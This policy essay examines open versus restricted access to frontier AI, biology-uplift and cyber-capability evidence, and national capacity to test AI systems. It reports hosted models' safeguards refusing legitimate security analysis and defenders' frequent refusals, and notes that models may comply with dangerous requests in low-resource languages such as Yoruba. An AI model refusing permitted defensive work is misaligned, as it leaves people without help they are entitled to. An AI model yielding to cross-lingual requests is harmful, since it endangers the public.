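Many people worry most about biology, where an amateur with expert advice might do enormous harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this concern in a laboratory near Boston. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

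Hong and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to use the internet without AI. The other half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is closer to a test of open-weight models than of ordinary chatbots. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated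 that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

The trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI, because only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both the novices and the models.

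The age of the models further limits the conclusions. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only six weeks into the eight-week trial. In April 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, too close to GPT-5's 150.0 to separate the two. If general ability carries over to biology, the trial roughly indicates what a novice could have done with a freely downloadable model in spring 2026. It is a poor guide to what novices could do with stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, which already scored 158 that April.

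Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Novices will also get better at asking for help, and the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. But participants had a well-stocked laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find or build.

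The trial should also lower expectations of the benefits of access. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle a pipette better than text does. Trainee laboratory technicians may therefore still need a teacher even if their government gives them a chatbot.

### Whether openness helps defenders

Supporters of open models argue that openness makes AI safer because researchers can examine a model they have downloaded, defenders can use it without asking permission, and fewer people can abuse their control over the technology.

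Safety research is a sound argument for wider access, but it doesn't always require public release. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, needs the model's weights. A government institute might get them from a developer under a confidential agreement, as testers do, but a university in Nairobi has little chance of that and depends on what it can download. Seger and colleagues add that the benefit of outside scrutiny rests on the assumption that more people looking at a model will find more of its flaws. Those who find flaws also need a developer who can act on them, which is difficult once thousands of people have their own copies.

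The best evidence that wider access helps defenders is Hugging Face's own account of the July attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands and they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the records did not have to leave the company.

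This is the experience of one company, whose business depends on open models. Hugging Face itself says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". One case also can't show whether open models help defenders more than they help attackers. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also getting frequent refusals from frontier models. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for defenders it had vetted. Vetted access could have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had applied before the attack.

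Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies handle risk, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment supports him on speed, because attackers could use the fixes before users had installed them. Delangue's point holds better for organisations with skilled staff and their own machines, such as Hugging Face, than for most hospitals.

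The Paris Call for AI safety and security, of November 2026, makes room for both views. In the version that the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, developers accept the importance of tackling the removal of safeguards while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes". The signatories therefore treat openness as having both safety benefits and safety risks. They include Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models score highest on the cyber tests, so even a firm promise would not have covered the developers who matter most. AISI thinks developers could reduce the risk substantially by combining measures in training, auditing and access, though no current method guarantees safety.

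### Who received the strongest cyber models

The developers of the strongest closed models have moved towards restricted access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers. Instead it started a programme for organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

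These partners soon found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. It said it could not yet sell the model widely because it did not have good enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did.

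There is still disagreement about how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026) describes the early fears about it as apparently overstated. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building working attacks (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). AISI tested the model but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. These judgements are compatible, since a model can be much better than its predecessors at attacking software and still fail against an alert security team.

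OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by capability when it released the model in September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme received it first, and paying customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

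Only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that they include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the testers are foreign organisations. Individuals, companies and governments can apply to Daybreak for access to OpenAI's cyber tools, and should expect questions about their security work, according to OpenAI's application page. An American company therefore decides whether a ministry in Kenya that applies gets access.

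### Europe's reaction

For the first weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the European Union had no access to it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, without technical details, EU regulators could do little to judge the danger or set priorities for defence. Daniel Privitera, who runs the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for securing access to such models. Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk, apparently even without evaluating it, according to the law firm CMS in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, but classifying a model does not help defenders use it.

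Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision on 1 June, and the two sides began to discuss secure arrangements. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon researchers' discovery, the US government ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

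The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", Euronews reported in June 2026. Its officials went to the White House to discuss regaining access. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, wrote in *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that the long-feared "kill switch" had become real, and called for more European autonomy. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed after Washington showed it could cut them off at once.

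Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A group of American organisations had already received approval on 26 June to use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners were still waiting. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the order had cut ENISA off too. But MLex reported that the Commission said on 1 July that the invitation to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The Commission was better placed to know, so ENISA probably lost promised early access rather than a tool its staff were already using.

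The order seems to have achieved little for safety. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company has an interest in this finding, but it also says that US government testers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the US government withheld a closed model from its allies because of capabilities that were available in other models.

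Whether restricted access left foreign defenders exposed depends on the software they use. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found, a hospital in Lyon that installs the update gains as much as one in Boston. But if a French agency writes its own tax software, nobody else will look for the flaws in it. The complaints from Europe concern delayed access, and none cites an attack that access would have prevented. Attackers were also waiting for models of this strength. If open models lagged by six to seven months from April, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, but Kimi K3's results suggest they may take longer.

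The comparison between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 is the strongest support for the argument that openness makes power less concentrated. Washington could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but it could not have done the same to GLM-5.2, which is open-weight. An ally in a dispute with Washington can rely on an open-weight model because it cannot be withdrawn, but for the same reason it cannot be taken away from a criminal.

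### Medicines without the drug-discovery tool

Seger and colleagues suggest a way to avoid part of this dilemma. In their example of the drug-discovery tool, a designated user, perhaps licensed, could run the tool on behalf of everyone else.

Suppose that only a licensed laboratory can use an AI model that searches for drug molecules. A university in Kampala wants a treatment for sleeping sickness, so it sends the laboratory a description of the protein that the drug should block. The laboratory's staff check who is asking and why, run the search themselves and send back a short list of promising molecules. The university tests them, and a manufacturer produces the one that works. Patients in Uganda get the medicine, and nobody outside the laboratory can use the model to search for poisons.

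This demands a lot of the laboratory, which has to protect the tool from thieves and from its own staff, and reject dangerous requests without turning away unfamiliar universities. It must choose projects by how many people need the medicine rather than by who can pay, or treatments for baldness will be developed before treatments for sleeping sickness. It also needs an agreement with manufacturers on price, because patients gain nothing from a drug they can't afford. Someone independent should be able to inspect the laboratory and hear appeals from people it has refused. If the laboratory fails at these tasks, the tool may be safe but benefit only a few people.

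Project Glasswing works similarly, with security fixes in place of medicines. Fixes are easy to copy, so the benefits can spread widely, although the Firefox experiment shows that they must also spread quickly. The comparison does not hold for a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, because the benefit comes from using the tool itself. Most of the access that governments promise is of this kind and carries far less risk, so there is little reason to restrict it.

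Anthropic's choice of partners also shows how hard it is to select projects fairly. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a scarce tool, but most countries, including Kenya, have fewer than 100 million inhabitants. A national power company in such a country could rank low on the list even if an attack would cut off all its customers. Anthropic says it intends to expand much further abroad, but the events of June showed that its own government can overrule it. Countries that depend on such a laboratory or company would also need an agreement with the government of the country where it operates.

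## Whether capacity building helps countries check AI systems

A government that buys or downloads an AI system has to rely on what the developer says about how it behaves, unless somebody the government trusts can test it. Many supporters of the access agenda argue that the experts, data and computing power a country needs to use AI would also let it do that testing. If they are right, some spending on access also funds safety.

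### The case that access supports safety

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar argument two months before the New Delhi summit, in its paper on safe adoption in lower-income countries. It proposes that countries share models and datasets as public infrastructure, with standards for safety and consent built in from the start. This could save a lot of testing. If ten health ministries build on one shared model, its hosts can examine it once for all of them, instead of each ministry having to examine a model it bought separately. But any flaw the hosts miss would reach all ten ministries.

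The Oxford paper also calls for a review, led by lower-income countries, of AI's effects once it is in use. The review would cover successes as well as harms that get little attention in global policy, such as biometric surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label training data. A ministry could then look up what had gone wrong elsewhere before signing a contract. The paper asked India to commission the review at the summit, but no title on IndiaAI's list of outcomes describes anything like it.

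Testing can also give a country influence. Rudra Chaudhuri, who works for an initiative linked to the Observer Research Foundation, warns in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that India could become a "rule-taker". He says India has a seat in most of the bodies now writing AI standards, but "a voice without evidence carries little weight". A delegate who can show that a model fails in Hindi has a better case than one who only suspects it. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior Indian foreign minister, told the UN's Dialogue in July that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI.

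Some supporters go further and expect countries that gain from AI to accept common rules more readily. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist on the UN's scientific panel, comes close to this view in The Indian Express' *An expert member of the world’s first global scientific body on AI*. He favours a minimum set of global regulations, partly because many countries in Asia and Africa may be unable to write strong rules of their own. But he worries that talk of AI's dangers could lead to something like the nuclear regime, in which only certain countries and companies may develop AI freely. Governments that expect to be shut out have little reason to support international rules, and a share of the benefits might reassure them.

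Countries that gain from AI may be more willing to accept common rules, but there is little evidence of this so far. The United States has probably gained more from AI than any other country, and it rejects global governance of it. Sierra Leone, one of the poorest countries in the world, signed the Paris Call, which offered almost nothing on access. Governments that profit from AI can just as easily oppose rules that would slow it down or make it more expensive. Capacity building may help countries check AI systems without making them want common rules.

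### What a ministry would need

Suppose Nigeria's health ministry wants to buy a telephone chatbot that advises pregnant women in Yoruba. The model may have done well in its developer's tests, but the ministry is buying a complete system, including speech recognition and a phone service. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written about the difference between a model and a complete system, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that work. The summary discusses testing the complete system in realistic conditions, with data that represent its users, and judging how it reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

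Midwives would therefore write down the questions women ask them, including some about danger signs that require a referral, such as heavy bleeding. Women would ask the chatbot these questions over ordinary phone lines to test its speech recognition, which may be poor in Yoruba. Yoruba-speaking clinicians would mark the answers, since an automatic grader might misread Yoruba as badly as the chatbot does.

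France's evaluation institute advises testers who are short of time and money to start with the decision the test will inform, and to run a simple test before an elaborate one. For example, if a chatbot misses heavy bleeding in three of the first twenty test calls, a ministry can decline to buy it without paying for a longer study.

All this takes clinicians, a few engineers and some recordings, but hardly any computing power. Even if the ministry ran an open-weight model itself, a week on a server with eight GPUs would cost about 900 dollars at India's subsidised rate. The argument that access supports safety is strongest here, because a country that trains engineers and collects Yoruba speech so that its start-ups can build products will already have most of what it needs to test them.

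Testing for severe risks is harder. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a government needs specialist biologists, secure premises and, ideally, a version of the model without safeguards, none of which a national training scheme for programmers would provide. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the version without safeguards.

Language also affects severe risks. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests largely by training them on examples. If nearly all the examples are in English, a model may comply with a request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, and anyone with a translation program could exploit this. The weakness could therefore endanger people in any country. Yoruba speakers who know how to test models are best placed to find it, so rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for evaluators in poorer ones.

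### The Trusted AI Commons

Of the New Delhi outputs, the Trusted AI Commons, a planned library of free tools for testing AI, comes closest to meeting this need. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Centre for Public Policy Research, lists the library's contents as evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. Anyone may use them, though they were designed mainly for countries with few resources. Ravindran, who helped develop the framework, gives the example of someone testing an AI system for farming, who could find the tools, benchmarks, datasets and testing procedures in one place.

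Twenty-two countries and the UN children's agency UNICEF had endorsed the Commons by February 2026, according to CPPR. The countries include Brazil, Nigeria, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. CPPR also counts 22 countries behind the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the summit's main text on access. Governments give up nothing by endorsing either document, but they were about as willing to support shared testing tools as shared computing power and data. This is some evidence against the view that the access agenda left no room for safety.

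India will host a small secretariat for the Commons, a steering group will meet informally twice a year, and volunteers will contribute material. After the summit, Ravindran told The Indian Express that the IndiaAI Mission still had to find a suitable organisation to manage the Commons, which would not commission new tools at first. It will depend on tools from others, such as Google and his own centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

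At the summit, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and partners including Mozilla, Mistral and Britain's AI Security Institute invited developers to submit open-source testing tools by the end of March. Selected tools go into the OECD's existing catalogue, and the submissions are meant to inform the Commons. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026) says the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, plans to expand the catalogue and also contribute to the Commons.

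The organisers of the call compared such tools to early open-source antivirus software, which gave people without expertise the confidence to use computers. The comparison is too generous, because antivirus software finds and removes known threats, while a benchmark only produces a score that somebody still has to interpret and act on.

The governments call the Commons "voluntary and non-binding" in the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, and the framework itself creates no duties or liability. The Guidance Note on AI Governance, another of the summit's documents, is also voluntary. A ministry can use voluntary tools to start testing without waiting for a treaty, but it can't use them to make a reluctant supplier cooperate.

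An open library must also leave some things out. Canada's AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible but to withhold sensitive details, such as data on chemical and biological hazards and successful methods of bypassing safeguards. Attackers could use that material, and developers' models could learn the answers in advance. The Commons may help Nigeria test a chatbot for pregnant women, but it will probably never contain the most important tests for severe risks. Countries would have to get those through confidential agreements.

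Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civic groups, welcomes the effort to spread technical tools but finds it too narrow. In *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, it calls for reform that takes account of legal, social and political realities. Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist, gave a related warning at the summit, according to Digital Watch's session summary, *Ensuring Safe AI*. He said that a testing framework may impose outside solutions that conflict with regional values if local people don't understand and support it. In the Nigerian case, the midwives' results would be useless unless an official had the authority to stop the purchase.

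### What thirteen developers promised to measure

Developers know far more than any ministry about how people use their models. Thirteen of them promised under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments to publish some of that knowledge in anonymous, aggregated form. At least four of the thirteen are Indian (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket), according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

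Regulators, like labour ministries, could use these data. If a large share of questions in Swahili were about medicines, Kenyan and Tanzanian officials would know which systems to test first. But they would have to trust the figures, because each company decides what to count and holds the original records.

The companies' other promise was about testing in neglected languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as non-binding but the first of its kind, and credits years of research and advocacy for it.

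Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) overstates the two promises by calling them "a pair of safety commitments". A company could keep its promise on languages by checking how well its model summarises a news story in Yoruba, without ever asking the model in Yoruba for help with a weapon. That promise would become a safety commitment only if the tests covered severe risks.

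According to *The Big Picture*, an account of the terms by the consultancy The Asia Group, the companies should publish their usage data by the next AI summit. The summit is in June 2027, so no company has missed the deadline yet. The companies are also expected to report progress through existing channels, so outsiders at least know where to look. One such channel is the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, under which developers voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. The language tests apparently have no deadline or minimum number of languages, so a developer could add a single language and claim to have kept its word.

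### Who can test models now

Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing AI systems through a network that began in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Brazil, Nigeria and China are not members.

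The members used to call themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego, they adopted the longer name, without the word "safety", and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The work has continued, and the UK AI Security Institute says the members finished their first guide for independent evaluators in 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. The guide is public, so a university in Dhaka can follow it without belonging to the network.

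Kenya is the network's only member outside the group of rich economies. It was also the only African country at the launch, represented by its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. It is unclear how many people in the Kenyan government can test a frontier model. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. Evaluators may hesitate to criticise a model if its developer might pay for their next project.

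Kenya also has no law specifically about AI and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019. Officials who found a dangerous fault unrelated to personal data might therefore struggle to have it corrected. Oversight requires legal power as well as technical skill, and a seat in the network helps only with the skill.

Membership also does not guarantee access to models. The European Union belongs to the network, but in the spring of 2026 it went weeks without access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Britain's institute could test. Chaudhuri notes that the British institute has its own partnerships with Google DeepMind and other laboratories. If the EU had to wait, Kenya has little reason to expect early access.

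India's government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, with the technology ministry at its centre and companies and research institutions as partners. It advertised for a director in May 2026 but had not formally set up the institute by October. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that the IndiaAI Mission had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and intended to add more once the institute existed. The mission's total budget for this work is about 2.2 million dollars, or about 170,000 dollars per project if divided equally among the 13.

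Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Chaudhuri is slightly more optimistic and says work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models that reach Indian users. Military officers also ask him how they can know whether an Indian-built model is suitable for them.

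India has tens of thousands of subsidised GPUs, many of them reportedly idle, and a large supply of engineers, but these have not been enough to produce a working institute for checking AI systems. India has lacked an organisation with that job and a person to lead it, and its government could have provided both without buying more chips. This seriously weakens the claim that access supports safety, because most countries have fewer resources than India and no greater incentive to create such an organisation.

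### Sharing the work of testing

Most countries don't need a full AI testing institute of their own. Tejas Bharadwaj, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, suggests that the Geneva summit could discuss an international institution, like the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models for everyone. He points out that testing is expensive and that large companies and state-backed institutes do most of it. But developers would have to hand over their models to such an institution, and Bharadwaj sees little interest among the leading AI countries in a global watchdog.

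The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* recommends a looser arrangement in which national and regional institutes would share methods, benchmarks and incident reports, much as independent networks make up the internet. It argues that building regional capacity may do more good than setting up isolated national bodies, and mentions the Smart Africa AI Council as a possible starting point. This would suit languages spoken in several countries. One laboratory could test AI systems in Yoruba for both Nigeria and Benin, so neither government would have to train a complete team.

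For that to work, governments would have to accept each other's results. According to a UN transcript, a speaker at the UN's Dialogue in Geneva proposed working towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates, along with methods for evaluating AI in many languages. Mutual recognition would save small countries a lot of money, but it could also leave them relying on a foreign certificate for a system that nobody had tested in their language. They would still need enough expertise to know when to ask for another test.

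India could sell AI testing to others. In Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*, the founders of AI Safety Connect, an advocacy group based in Paris, compare this opportunity to India's success in making generic drugs. One of them, Cyrus Hodes, thinks tools for safety and security could be worth 300 billion dollars to India, but he promotes the field, so his forecast deserves caution. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a generics company can buy the original drug and analyse it, while an Indian laboratory needs the developer's permission to test a closed model thoroughly.

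### Whether the money goes to adoption

Sceptics object that capacity building mostly pays for adoption and skills, so countries never gain the promised ability to check AI. The twelve outcome documents IndiaAI lists allow a rough test. The table groups them by main purpose, judged in some cases from the title alone.

| Main purpose | Outcome documents |
|---|---|
| Testing AI or protecting people from harm | Framework for the Trusted AI Commons; Guidance Note on AI Governance; AI and Child Safety |
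| Wider access, skills or use | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI; Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI; Guiding Principles for Skilling & Reskilling; Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Usage data and language tests | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments |
| Environment and efficient use of energy and water | AI and Climate; Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative and Efficient AI |
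| Several purposes or too general to place | AI Impact Summit Declaration; Human Flourishing with AI |

Three of the twelve items are mainly about checking AI or preventing harm, and the companies' commitments could also help with this if the language tests cover safeguards. The list leaves out MAITRI, the Global AI Impact Commons and a playbook on changes in employment that came out of work with the International Labour Organization. All three are about access, skills or use, so including them would make the count three out of fifteen. The organisers in New Delhi gave oversight some attention, but most of the items were about other things.

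The funding imbalance is far greater, as the IndiaAI Mission's tiny budget for safety work shows. In Nairobi, a week before the New Delhi summit, the governments of Kenya and Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced computing time for 130 African innovators. According to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), the innovators work on climate resilience, food security and voice AI in local languages, and the aim is to help them develop, deploy and scale AI. These are good causes, but they all involve building and using AI.

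Supporters can fairly say that spending on adoption also trains future testers. An engineer who adapts a speech model to Yoruba soon learns where the model makes mistakes. But she has little reason to publicise the faults of her employer's product and no right to examine a competitor's. Independent testers need their own funding and a clear mandate, which programmes for start-ups don't provide.

The remedy need not cost much. The organisers in Nairobi could have reserved ten of the 130 places for teams that test other people's systems. Governments can also use their power as customers. The Nigerian ministry could require in its contract that midwives test the chatbot before launch and after every major update. At the session that Digital Watch summarised, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft recommended continuous monitoring after launch, so suppliers may not object in principle. But the ministry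 would have to be willing to cancel the service if it failed, which is much harder when no other supplier offers one in Yoruba.
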